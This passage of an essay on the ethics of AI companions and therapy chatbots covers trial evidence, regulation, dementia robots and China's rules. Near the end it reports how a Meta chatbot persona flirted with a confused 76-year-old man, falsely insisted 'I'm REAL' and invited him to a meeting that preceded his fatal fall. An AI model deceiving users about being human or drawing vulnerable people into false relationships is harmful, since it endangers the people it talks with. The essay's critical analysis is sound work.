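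OpenAI's trusted contact is a mild version of an instruction given before a crisis, since the user agrees only to an alert. The difficult part of a fuller version is deciding when she can cancel it. The instruction wouldn't bind her if she could cancel it mid-crisis, but making it permanent would hold her to an old decision when she may have good reasons for a different one. A delay of two or three days before a cancellation takes effect seems a fair compromise. She should still be able to remove a particular person at once, because she may become afraid of someone she once trusted.

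Users have to consent to such an arrangement knowingly and freely. A company that switched it on for everyone would again be relying on consent through its terms of service, and an employer or a relative might press someone to sign. The arrangement also works only for people who see a crisis coming. Someone with bipolar disorder may know the signs of her illness from experience, but Brooks had no such history and would not have thought to leave instructions in case a chatbot convinced him that he had to save the internet.

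## Chatbots that offer therapy

Some companies sell chatbots that claim to provide psychological help, whereas most people who confide in ChatGPT have not asked it to treat them. Someone who downloads a therapy chatbot has invited questions about her mood, so its maker has less to justify than a company whose general assistant guesses that she is unwell. But she is also relying on its claim to help, which she can't easily check and may badly want to believe.

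### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing a therapy chatbot called Therabot since 2019. It runs on a language model that they trained further on mental health conversations chosen by experts. It draws on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits that keep them low or anxious. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) is the first published clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, which composes its own replies instead of picking them from a script.

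The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 people access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it if they wished for another four.

The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, reports that the Therabot group's average score on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27 fell by 6.1 points in four weeks, compared with 2.6 points for the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. At four weeks, Therabot users had also improved more than the waiting list in anxiety and in worries about their weight, by about 0.8 standard deviations.

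Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports reductions of 51 per cent in depression, 31 per cent in anxiety and 19 per cent in eating concerns. Those percentages describe only the people who had Therabot. People on the waiting list also became less depressed, improving more than two fifths as much over the first four weeks, so the 3.5-point gap between the groups is a better guide to what the app added.

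Staff read Therabot's messages after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times because they were worried about someone's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Users sent 260 messages each on average, so staff intervened about once for every thousand user messages, or once for every four users. If a million people used the app in the same way, staff would have to intervene about 260,000 times. The trial shows that Therabot helped people under supervision, but not what would have happened on those 28 occasions if staff hadn't stepped in.

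The waiting list is also a problem because people knew which group they were in, and those with the app got daily prompts, attention and a reason to expect improvement. Any of these could have helped, regardless of what Therabot said. Being on a waiting list may also slow people's recovery. When Toshi Furukawa and colleagues compared trials of therapy for depression in 2014, people on waiting lists did worse than people given no treatment, perhaps because those waiting had put off trying anything else. About 27 per cent of the Therabot participants were also in other treatment, and the researchers followed them for only eight weeks.

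Nicholas Jacobson and Michael Heinz, who led the trial, have since founded a company to bring Therabot to the public. Therabot was still in testing in July 2026. The two still warn that such systems can be dangerous in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

### Trials against other kinds of help

Comparing a therapy chatbot with another activity can show whether the therapy matters. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. ChatMind follows a method for helping people find one small step that would improve their situation. The ChatGPT group just talked about whatever was bothering them.

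On one of two depression measures, both chatbot groups improved by nearly half a standard deviation more than the group without a chatbot. Neither did significantly better on the other depression measure, on anxiety or on well-being. ChatMind was no better than ChatGPT on any measure, and its users were less likely to finish their sessions. The trial was too small to detect a modest difference between the two, so ChatMind's method may still add some benefit. But the result is consistent with the trials of everyday chatbot use, which suggest that ordinary conversation supplies much of the benefit.

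A much larger trial at an Israeli university compared a chatbot called Kai with group therapy and a waiting list. According to Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants*, Anat Shoshani and colleagues enrolled 995 distressed students for three months. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the Kai group finished 2.17 points better than the therapy group and 2.15 points better than the waiting list. The two figures are almost the same, which means that group therapy did no more for anxiety than waiting did, although headlines said that a chatbot had beaten therapy. The therapy groups met weekly, with about twenty students and one psychologist. NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ-терапевт в кармане* reports that the study took place in wartime. Kai and group therapy had about the same effect on depression.

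Kai's advantage in reducing anxiety lasted for at least three months after the course ended, but *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review of 18 trials in which chatbots reduced depression and anxiety for a while and had no substantial effect three months later. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, combined ten trials with 1,301 participants and found a moderate improvement in depression but none in anxiety. Eight of the ten trials tested older chatbots with prepared replies, so the results are weak evidence about systems like Therabot. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports on a chatbot that did not help people around the time of childbirth.

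A therapy chatbot can probably make some people with mild or moderate depression feel better for a few weeks or months. It is much less certain that the therapy causes the improvement.

### Koko's experiment

Koko, a non-profit online service, tested AI on people seeking support without first asking for their consent in the way a clinical trial would. Its users describe what is troubling them, and strangers write back with a few sentences of encouragement. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. The strangers could have GPT-3 draft a reply, then send it, edit it or write their own.

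Morris reported that people rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those humans had written alone, and that response times fell by half, to under a minute. Koko still dropped the feature. Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned a machine had helped, because simulated empathy felt "weird, empty".

Many readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the bot's role from people in distress and told them only afterwards. Morris replied that the helpers had chosen to use the feature, that recipients saw a label on messages a bot had helped to write, and that the people who found it empty were his own team. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025), a review of 101 articles, records the charge that Koko deceived its users by replacing their peers with ChatGPT. The charge is wrong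 about the model and, if Morris's account is right, also wrong that peers were replaced, since a person approved each message.

The label arrived with the message, though, so it didn't amount to consent. David Ingram reported for NBC News that month that recipients could avoid the experiment only by not reading the reply. Critics said this was research on vulnerable people without informed consent. Morris argued that the experiment would have been exempt from the usual consent requirement because it added no risk and collected nothing that could identify anyone. As with Facebook's news feed experiment, the federal rules on human research probably didn't apply to a private organisation.

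Koko told people more than Facebook did, and its aim was kinder. But its users had come for help, and part of what they wanted may have been knowing that another person had taken the trouble to answer. A high rating shows that a user liked the reply, but not whether she would have minded how little effort it took.

### Therapeutic misconception

In 1982 Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz described psychiatric patients who had joined research studies and believed that everything in the studies was arranged for their benefit. Some believed this even after researchers had explained that chance would decide which treatment they got. Appelbaum and his colleagues called this belief the therapeutic misconception.

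*Fatal deception* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots. A user has the misconception if she mistakes a general-purpose chatbot's warmth for treatment, and so expects too much of it and overlooks what it can't do. Bélisle-Pipon relies heavily on seven lawsuits against OpenAI, including Allan Brooks's, and draws firmer conclusions about how ChatGPT was designed than untested allegations can support. But users can have this misconception whether or not the allegations are true. A chatbot that only comforts a user may feel like therapy to her, but a therapist would also question beliefs that keep her ill, even though that is hard to hear.

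Suppose the widow talks to her assistant about her grief every night and feels better afterwards. She may conclude that she is already getting help and turn down a place in a bereavement group. She knows the assistant is software, but she is mistaken about what the conversations are doing for her.

The usual remedy for users mistaking a chatbot for a therapist is a notice saying that it isn't one. This works if a user thinks a professional is typing or that a health service has approved the app. It works less well when the chatbot's kind replies keep renewing the impression of talking to a therapist. Tavory (2024), in *Regulating AI in Mental Health*, quotes the ethicists Sedlakova and Trachsel, who think people easily form false expectations of a chatbot that talks like a therapist, even if it says it is only a robot.

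For *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 experts in health, technology and ethics. One expert compared disclaimers to the label on a packet of biscuits, because people eat the biscuits with the label in front of them. Cooper and colleagues expect prominent warnings to put off some vulnerable users without solving the problem. None of these writers tested a disclaimer on users, but Appelbaum's patients are a discouraging precedent, because researchers had told them the truth in person.

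Bélisle-Pipon also thinks users easily ignore disclaimers, yet he recommends permanent ones, along with limits on use and human supervision. In dangerous moments, he would have a chatbot break the user's immersion by stating that it is an AI and withholding validation, but a person in despair might hear this as one more rejection.

Doctors use a better method called teach-back, asking patients to explain in their own words what they have just been told. A chatbot could ask the widow what she hopes the conversations will do for her, and whether anyone else is helping her with her grief. If she says the conversations are her counselling, it can tell her what a counsellor would add and help her find one. Her answers would also show whether she has what Appelbaum and Grisso call appreciation, which can't be learned from a ticked box beside a disclaimer.

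### What a therapist takes on

Chatbots can now imitate much of a licensed therapist's technique. In a Limbic press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, clinicians rated transcripts without knowing who had conducted the sessions. About three quarters of the sessions with Limbic's system scored above the level reached by the top tenth of human sessions. But *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a chatbot that showed plenty of empathy but did not consistently fit CBT techniques to the person. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025), eight mental health workers tried the apps Wysa and Replika and also found the care generic. In all three studies, professionals judged the quality of the sessions, and patients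 may remain ill even after sessions that professionals rate highly.

A therapist also has duties, such as confidentiality, that skill can't replace. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues report that health privacy laws generally cover doctors and hospitals but not chatbot apps, and that professional codes do not bind the companies that sell the apps. Tavory observes that a therapist wouldn't use a patient's consent to make money from her secrets, whereas an app's privacy policy often allows the company to do so.

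Another is the duty to act, which covers more than emergencies. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 users of a chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI, without a comparison group. The average improvement was large, but 57.2 per cent were in a group that did not respond. A therapist whose patient isn't getting better should try something else or refer her to a colleague, but an app can carry on with the same exercises for as long as she keeps opening it. One clinician told Cooper and colleagues that an early step with new patients is to speak to their family and friends, with permission, and learn who could help later. Chatbots don't usually do this.

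Therapists also answer to other people. Trainees discuss their cases with a supervisor, and a licensing board can end the career of a therapist who exploits a patient. Therabot's staff provided some of this supervision by reading its messages, but it had only 106 users.

Finally, therapy is supposed to end. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists must stop when a client no longer needs therapy, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. Bélisle-Pipon contrasts the therapist's aim of making the patient independent with a chatbot company's interest in keeping the user. Human therapists also earn money from long treatments, but a patient can hold them to the duty to stop. A company that sells a subscription app breaks no rule by keeping its users, and it loses them if the app cures them.

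Tavory quotes a message in which a mental health bot told someone called Rachel that it had been a privilege to support her, apologised, and said it would be available only in a paid version from 18 May. Her free support ended because the company had changed its prices, whether or not she was any better.

### Care ethics

Tavory thinks current regulation would not address what was wrong with that message. Most AI rules rest on principles such as privacy, fairness, transparency and human oversight. The bot could have followed all of these and still dropped Rachel, because none concerns the relationship it had formed with her.

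Tavory therefore turns to the ethics of care, which grew out of Carol Gilligan's work in the 1980s. It starts from the premise that people depend on one another, and concerns what people owe those whose care they take on. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, attending to how the person responds, and sharing the work fairly among everyone involved.

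For a chatbot company, noticing would include finding out which of its users' needs the product can't meet, and responsibility would include planning how the support will end before anyone relies on it. Tavory also wants companies to keep users' secrets as a therapist would, test their products even when no regulator requires it, and offer users a way to reach a human. Balkin's duty of loyalty would forbid a company from using Rachel's secrets against her. A duty of care would also require it to consider what happens to her on 19 May.

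Attentive care requires information about the user. Tavory asks companies to monitor how users respond but, where possible, to store nothing that could identify them. Keeping the record on the user's own phone, as Tavory suggests, helps protect privacy but makes it harder for staff to notice that the user is getting worse. Tavory would leave many of these questions to ethics committees, and concedes that critics may object that the committees only advise and work case by case. Some of the duties are definite enough for a law, however. A regulator could require a month's notice, a summary that the user can take to a doctor, and a referral.

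### Illinois and the FDA

Illinois chose a stricter approach in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy in the state, and a company that offers it through AI can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. A therapist may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, and for notes from recorded sessions if the patient agrees in writing. The AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with patients or detect their emotions, and the therapist must review any treatment it recommends. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

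This protects people from an app that poses as a therapist and is accountable to nobody. It also seems to rule out Therabot, even with a clinician monitoring every message, while leaving people free to tell ChatGPT the same things. Devi Shastri reported for the Associated Press that September that Slingshot AI had stopped offering its app, Ash, in Illinois and had complained to users there that the law left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The complaint is largely right, though the company has an obvious interest in making it. A law about who may claim to offer therapy does little about a chatbot that people choose to use as a therapist. Utah's law of the same year allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are not human and protect users' health information.

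Federal regulation has a similar gap. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device largely by what its maker says it is for. An app marketed as a treatment for depression is a device, and its maker has to show that it is safe and effective. An app marketed as help with stress can usually count as a wellness product, which the Federal Trade Commission regulates much more lightly, mainly by policing false advertising. A company can therefore avoid most scrutiny by promising less, even if the people who use its app are just as ill.

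Companies that seek FDA approval for a therapy chatbot may not survive the process. Cooper and colleagues describe how Woebot, a CBT chatbot with scripted replies that had operated in more than 120 countries, closed while seeking approval. The agency had not worked out how to regulate such a system, and rivals built on language models were competing without asking for approval. In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss generative AI in mental health, and Jacobson testified. By then the agency had not authorised any generative chatbot as a treatment.

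### Judging a chatbot by its promise

Cooper and colleagues look for a standard between full medical approval and almost no regulation. From their interviews and more than 100 policy documents, they conclude that the requirements for a tool should depend on what benefit is promised and to whom.

| | The maker supplies a product | The maker provides a service |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees relief of a particular condition | Over-the-counter drug, such as a therapy chatbot proven in trials | Primary care, such as a chatbot that guarantees effective treatment or a referral |
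| Promises healthy people some general benefit | Nutritional supplement, such as a chatbot that includes CBT but hasn't been tested as a whole | Yoga instructor, such as a journaling app that guides reflection |

Safety, effectiveness and fair access matter most in the top row. In the bottom row, whether people use the tool instead of seeing a doctor or their friends matters more than whether it works. The experts also wanted every tool to have an "active ingredient", a proven way of helping that its makers can name. ChatGPT has none when someone uses it to calm down. Several experts compared this to social media, whose makers also didn't know why people enjoyed it until they found that anger was much of the attraction.

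The experts disagreed about how much harm a benefit can justify. A psychiatric nurse cited lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in a thousand. Patients who know the risk may still sensibly take it. Another expert was unwilling to apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that helps most people but contributes to one child's suicide. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a doctor warns the patient about lamotrigine and watches for a rash.

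The proposal would improve on current practice by making companies state what their chatbots are for. Its weakness is that users may still mistake what a chatbot offers for treatment, which is known as the therapeutic misconception. If duties follow from promises, a company has a reason to promise only what a yoga instructor does while letting the chatbot's manner suggest much more. Cooper and colleagues recognize part of this problem when they note that the same chatbot may discuss dinner one minute and self-harm the next. A regulator should therefore count as a promise whatever a reasonable user would think the company is promising, including from how its chatbot talks. If a chatbot asks a user about her symptoms, remembers them and sets her exercises for next week, the company has promised something like treatment, regardless of any notice at the bottom of the screen.

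### When the alternative is no care

The main argument for allowing therapy chatbots is that many people will otherwise get no help. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23 per cent of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8 per cent in poorer ones, receive minimally adequate treatment. Waits for mental health services average more than three months. Jacobson says that nothing replaces in-person care, but that there are "nowhere near enough providers to go around". Some people avoid available treatment because they fear stigma or want to manage alone, and a few of them might talk to a chatbot.

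For people who can't reach a therapist, the waiting list in the Therabot trial is close to the right comparison, because they need to know whether Therabot is better than waiting. Over the trial's eight weeks, it was. But the trial did not study this group. About 60 per cent of participants had a university degree, and they had volunteered to try an AI therapist. The Kai trial excluded anyone who was suicidal. The evidence is weakest for people who are poor, very ill or uneasy with technology, who are also the most likely to have no alternative.

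Critics object that a cheap substitute for people who can't afford a therapist is unjust, even if it leaves each of them a little better off. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues report fears that health services will use chatbots to justify cutting skilled care where it is already scarce, and that universities will give students self-help software when meeting a therapist might help them more. Tavory also worries about a lower standard of care for those who can't pay, but adds that anyone who wants to block such chatbots has to say what people should have instead.

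The two arguments answer different questions. Suppose the widow's grief has become a depression, and her doctor offers her a therapy chatbot because the wait for a counsellor is seven months. If the chatbot is reasonably safe, she has good reason to accept, and forbidding it would make her suffer for a shortage she didn't cause. The critics' complaint is against whoever decides how many counsellors there are. It becomes much stronger if the health service records her as treated, because the queue will look shorter and the case for hiring more counsellors will look weaker. She should keep her place in the queue until a clinician who has spoken to her agrees that she no longer needs it.

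## Companion robots and chatbots for people with dementia

Unlike the widow, someone with advanced dementia may be unable to ask what a therapy chatbot does, think it over or turn it down. Other people therefore have to decide what to give her, and she may never understand what it is.

Imagine a retired judge who has always despised dolls. Years ago, in her mother's nursing home, she saw a resident cradling one and told her son never to let anyone do that to her. Now eighty-six, she lives in a nursing home herself. Most afternoons she weeps and rattles the locked doors, but she grows calm when somebody puts a robotic seal in her lap. She strokes it and talks to it. If she thinks it is alive, her comfort depends on a false belief, and nobody can get her informed consent to that.

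### The Paro trial

Paro, a robot from Japan, looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn baby. It responds to people and its surroundings by moving its flippers and tail, opening and closing its eyes, and crying like a seal. Nursing homes have good reason to want something like it. Agitated residents are hard to look after, and doctors often turn first to psychotropic drugs, which have known side effects and uncertain benefits.

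Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested the robotic seal Paro with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomised whole homes so that residents in one group would not come across another group's seal. Nine homes got Paro, ten got a plush version (Paro with its robotic features disabled), and nine carried on as usual. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, an assistant gave each resident in the Paro and plush groups a seal, left, and came back after fifteen minutes.

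The researchers filmed the residents and timed how long they looked at the seal, talked to it, or showed pleasure, distress or agitation. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Paro against toy | Paro against usual care | Toy against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Talking to the seal | 0.29 more | Not applicable | Not applicable |
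| Pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 more | No clear difference |
| Blank expression | No clear difference | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
| Agitation on film | No clear difference | 0.12 less | No clear difference |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Paro held people's attention much better than the toy did, but did not clearly improve their mood or agitation more than the toy. Its advantages over usual care were small. The staff ratings are weak evidence either way, because many staff did not fill in the questionnaire. The toy's one advantage over usual care is doubtful, because the two groups differed by nearly as much before the sessions began.

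Novelty explains part of the benefit. In the first week, residents' pleasure was 0.59 standard deviations higher with Paro than with the toy, but by the fifth week the difference was no longer clear. Five weeks after the sessions stopped, hardly any effect remained. A few residents also became angry, for instance because Paro interrupted what they were doing or because an assistant took it away. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be enough when money is short, and that Paro should be used when staff are busy but should not replace them.

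The toy is also relevant to whether the comfort depends on deception. If residents felt better because they mistook the seal for a living animal, a seal that moves and cries should have cheered them up more than one that lies still. After the first few weeks, it didn't clearly do so. But someone with severe dementia may also mistake a soft toy for an animal, and the trial did not measure what residents believed.

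### Companions that talk

Some newer companions for older people hold conversations. New York State's Office for the Aging has given hundreds of people ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot. In 2023 it announced a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness, based on users' own reports and with no comparison group. A 2025 review by Yuyi Yang and colleagues found nine studies of AI systems meant to relieve loneliness in older people. Six reported a significant reduction, particularly those that used social robots.

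These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about people like the judge, who may not be able to follow a conversation or report how lonely she feels. No trial of a talking companion for people with dementia seems to match the Australian one in size and care. A chatbot also has to reply if the judge asks when her mother is coming, a problem Paro avoids because it doesn't talk.

### The case against comforting robots

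*In the hands of machines?* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow, makes the best-known case against using robots as companions for older people. Robert Sparrow had already argued in *The march of the robot dogs* (2002) that people must systematically delude themselves to benefit much from a robot pet.

The Sparrows argue that robots can imitate love and concern but can't feel them. Anyone who feels loved by a robot is therefore mistaken, and whatever good the feeling does her depends on the mistake. The Sparrows think this is bad for two reasons. People have a duty to see the world as it is, though failing in it is only a minor fault. More importantly, most people want to have friends, and wouldn't be satisfied with only believing they did. The Sparrows cite Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that creates a convincing illusion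 of a better life. They think most of us would refuse to swap our real lives for it, even if we would be happier in the machine. They conclude that a robot that makes people happy by deceiving them harms them, and that anyone who intends the deception treats them as objects to be manipulated.

The first reason hardly applies to the judge, because nobody can have a duty they can't carry out. The second is better, because she may have wanted real company all her life and may still want it. This shows that the seal does not give her friendship, but she is not necessarily worse off holding it than weeping at the door, unless it replaces people who would otherwise have sat with her.

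The Sparrows fear that managers under pressure will be tempted to replace staff with robots, since staff accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian homes for people who need a lot of care. Even a cleaning robot could do harm, because the cleaner may be the only person a resident regularly talks to.

The concern about staffing is the stronger objection because it applies even if nobody is deceived. A care home can address it by recording how much time staff spend with each resident before and after the robot seals arrive.

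### Replies to the Sparrows

People can enjoy a robot without believing anything false about it. The Sparrows concede this in a footnote, but they compare the robot to an interesting view from a window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for company. That seems fair, but a good view is still worth giving to someone who spends her afternoons in tears. A person with mild dementia may know that Paro is a machine and like holding it anyway, much as Character.AI users can love a character they know is fictional. It is harder to tell what the judge believes. She may think the seal is alive, be playing along, or drift between the two, and asking her may not settle it.

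Relief from distress is also a need in itself. Hours of terror harm the judge even if she has nothing to fear, so by Wiggins's test she needs the terror to stop. The seal is one possible satisfier, but it may quieten her without meeting the need behind her distress. Agitation in dementia can come from pain, hunger or a full bladder, so staff should look for such causes before they offer her the seal.

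*The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) describes the "therapeutic lies" that carers already tell, such as assuring someone who asks for a dead parent that the parent will come tomorrow. Carers use these lies to relieve stress, prevent aggression and get people to take their medicine, but also to save time on explanations. The practice isn't right just because it is common, and some of these reasons are better than others. Sparing the judge fresh grief for her mother every afternoon benefits her, while saving time mostly benefits the carer.

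Lying is often unnecessary. A carer can ask the judge what her mother was like, which takes her longing seriously without promising a visit. Staff can also offer Paro without saying that it is alive. According to the paper on robot deception, better language models will make therapeutic lies more feasible for machines. That is a reason for caution, because a carer who tells such a lie knows the woman and can see how she reacts, while a company would be choosing the lie once for thousands of strangers.

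### Recognition by another person

In *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, Kreitmair (2025) draws on the philosopher Hegel to give a different account of what machines cannot provide. She argues that good medical care usually requires recognition, which means one person treating another as a subject whose reasons matter. For example, a patient who wants to postpone a heart test because her son needs her is asking her doctor to take that reason seriously, even if the doctor still advises against waiting.

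On this account, recognition must be given freely, by someone who is capable of consciousness and who is recognized in return. Kreitmair holds that chatbots meet none of these three conditions. In a company's demonstration, a chatbot nurse asks a patient about his grandchildren and the breed of his dog, but it makes no difference to the chatbot whether he lives or dies. She calls this "as-if recognition". Some patients prefer chatbots because they don't feel judged, but she replies that acceptance means something only when it comes from someone who could have disapproved.

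Kreitmair explicitly leaves open what her argument implies for patients who lack capacity. Because recognition has to be mutual, someone who can no longer treat others as subjects can't take part in it, so it may not be essential to their care. Kreitmair mentions the robotic seal Paro but declines to say whether using it is acceptable.

This exception should be narrow. A woman who can't consent to a trial may still know when a nurse is listening to her. If the judge stiffens when staff talk as if she weren't there, she is still asking for recognition, and only a person can give it. A nurse who treats her like an object wrongs her even when she can't give recognition in return. Kreitmair notes that the philosopher Arto Laitinen has proposed a broader notion, "adequate regard", that need not be mutual, but she doubts that chatbots can give even that.

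The argument therefore supports the judge's claim to human attention without ruling out the robot seal, since nobody expects a seal to understand her reasons. A talking companion that says it cares about her is harder to defend, because its words imitate what she is asking for.

### Proxy consent and present assent

When someone can't consent, a relative or another representative usually decides for her. One standard, substituted judgement, is to choose what she would have chosen. Another is to choose what is in her best interests. The judge's son would probably refuse the seal under the first standard but might accept it under the second. The Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales uses best interests, but requires the decision-maker to consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. It doesn't specify which should prevail when they conflict.

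The Australian researchers obtained written consent from residents who could give it and from the next of kin of those who couldn't. They also asked each resident for spoken assent at every session. Assent is much weaker than consent, because the judge can agree to hold the seal without understanding that it is a machine or that she is in a study. But it lets her decide whether she wants the seal in her lap now, which she does understand.

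If a woman with dementia refuses a robot seal, staff should normally not offer it again that afternoon, even if her son has signed a consent form. She may refuse by turning away or pushing it off, so staff have to watch her as well as ask. If they wrongly think she is refusing, she misses fifteen minutes of comfort, but forcing the seal on her when she is frightened could make her worse.

The assent of a person with dementia covers less when the companion talks. Welcoming a friendly voice doesn't authorise a company to record what she says or infer her moods from it. Somebody else has to decide whether to allow this, and should refuse any use of the recordings that doesn't serve her care.

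### Earlier values or present contentment

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the values a person held before developing dementia should govern decisions about her care. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good in the person's own judgement. He thought someone with advanced dementia can still enjoy things but can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so respecting her autonomy means respecting the view she formed when she could.

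Dworkin discussed a real patient, Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease and seemed remarkably happy. She painted the same picture day after day and enjoyed her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. He imagined that she had signed a document years before refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He concluded that respect for her autonomy required doctors to follow it, however much she now enjoyed her life.

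Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995) that carers should give priority to the patient as they are now. Many people don't plan their lives around a consistent set of values, so it is wrong to assume that everyone cares most about how their life fits together as a whole. People who write instructions for a future with dementia also know little about what it will be like, and can't revise them once they find out. Margo might have dreaded a life that turned out to contain a good deal of pleasure.

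Dworkin's view favours taking the seal away from the judge if her contempt for dolls was part of her idea of a dignified life and not just a matter of taste. Her son would have to consider how she lived, since one remark in a corridor isn't much evidence. The plush toy would be no better, because it is even closer to what she despised. On Dresser's view, she should keep the seal because it calms her and she shows no sign of feeling humiliated. She may have foreseen humiliation because she was healthy when she imagined herself in the other resident's place.

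Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) takes a middle position. She argues that many people with dementia can still value things, even if they can't think about their lives as a whole, and that carers should help them act on those values. If baby talk offends the judge, dignity still matters to her, and staff can respect it by offering her the seal without cooing over it.

Dresser's argument is stronger here, mainly because letting the judge hold a seal harms her earlier self much less than the afternoons of terror harm her now. The dispute over Margo is so hard because following her imagined document would end her life. The judge's earlier values should still influence how staff help her. Staff should first try things she would have welcomed, such as music, a walk or a visitor, and use the seal if those fail. They might also keep it out of the day room, where her former colleagues could see her with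 it.

### Big sis Billie

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey, set out to meet a woman who was in fact a Meta chatbot. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, draws on his family's account and the transcript of his chats. Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017 and had recently become lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

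The woman was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona Meta had created and offered through Facebook Messenger. His first message to it was the letter T, apparently a typing error. The chatbot began to flirt, though he never asked for romantic role-play. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused. When it said it had feelings for him, he suggested they wait and meet first. It proposed a meeting, and when he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it answered, "I'm REAL". It gave him an address in New York and a door code.

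His wife hid his phone, and his daughter tried to talk him out of going. The police told the family that they couldn't stop him. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. The chatbot had given him his reason for the trip, though it did not directly cause the fall.

Meta had labelled the chats as AI-generated in a notice at the top of the conversation, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the name, near a blue tick like the one Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* that a human name and an informal style make a chatbot seem more like a person, and this one had both. Meta's internal rules placed no restrictions on chatbots claiming to be real or suggesting meetings. The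 company declined to comment on the death. The Decoder reports that Senator Josh Hawley called for an investigation.

Both Paro and the Meta persona can give an impaired person a false belief, but the consequences differ greatly. If the judge thinks the seal is alive, she strokes it. Wongbandue packed a suitcase because he believed that a woman was waiting for him at an address in a city where he no longer knew anybody. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) warn that the illusion of a mind in a machine can lead to misplaced trust like his.

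The judge was also in distress before anyone gave her Paro, the robotic seal. Wongbandue may have been lonely, but the chatbot created the longing that drew him out of the house, and it kept going after he asked it to slow down. Nurses can watch the judge with Paro and take it away if it upsets her, whereas Wongbandue's family found the chatbot's messages only after his fall.

Wongbandue also wanted the truth, because he was trying to find out whether it was safe to believe what he read. His daughter thinks an honest answer would probably have deterred him. A therapeutic lie, by contrast, at least aims to spare someone pain, and a carer may reasonably doubt whether a woman who asks for her dead mother wants to hear about the funeral again. Requiring chatbots to answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether they are real would protect people like Wongbandue without anyone having to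 assess users' mental capacity first.

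## China's rules on human-like chatbots

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Artificial Intelligence Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, in force since 15 July 2026, require companies to do more than make their chatbots honest about what they are. A company can make its chatbot honest in this way without studying the person who asks, but the Measures also include duties it can carry out only if it notices how users feel and how much they depend on its chatbot.

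The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on 27 December 2025 and accepted comments for a month. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a major expansion of China's AI rules, from controlling content to preventing psychological harm. On 10 April the regulator issued the final text with four other government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security. Readers can easily mistake reports of the draft for descriptions of the law. Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone for Global AI*, for example, says that companies would have to tell people they were using AI at every login and again every two hours. The final measures don't set those times for telling people they are using AI, and their two-hour reminder is only about how long someone has been chatting.

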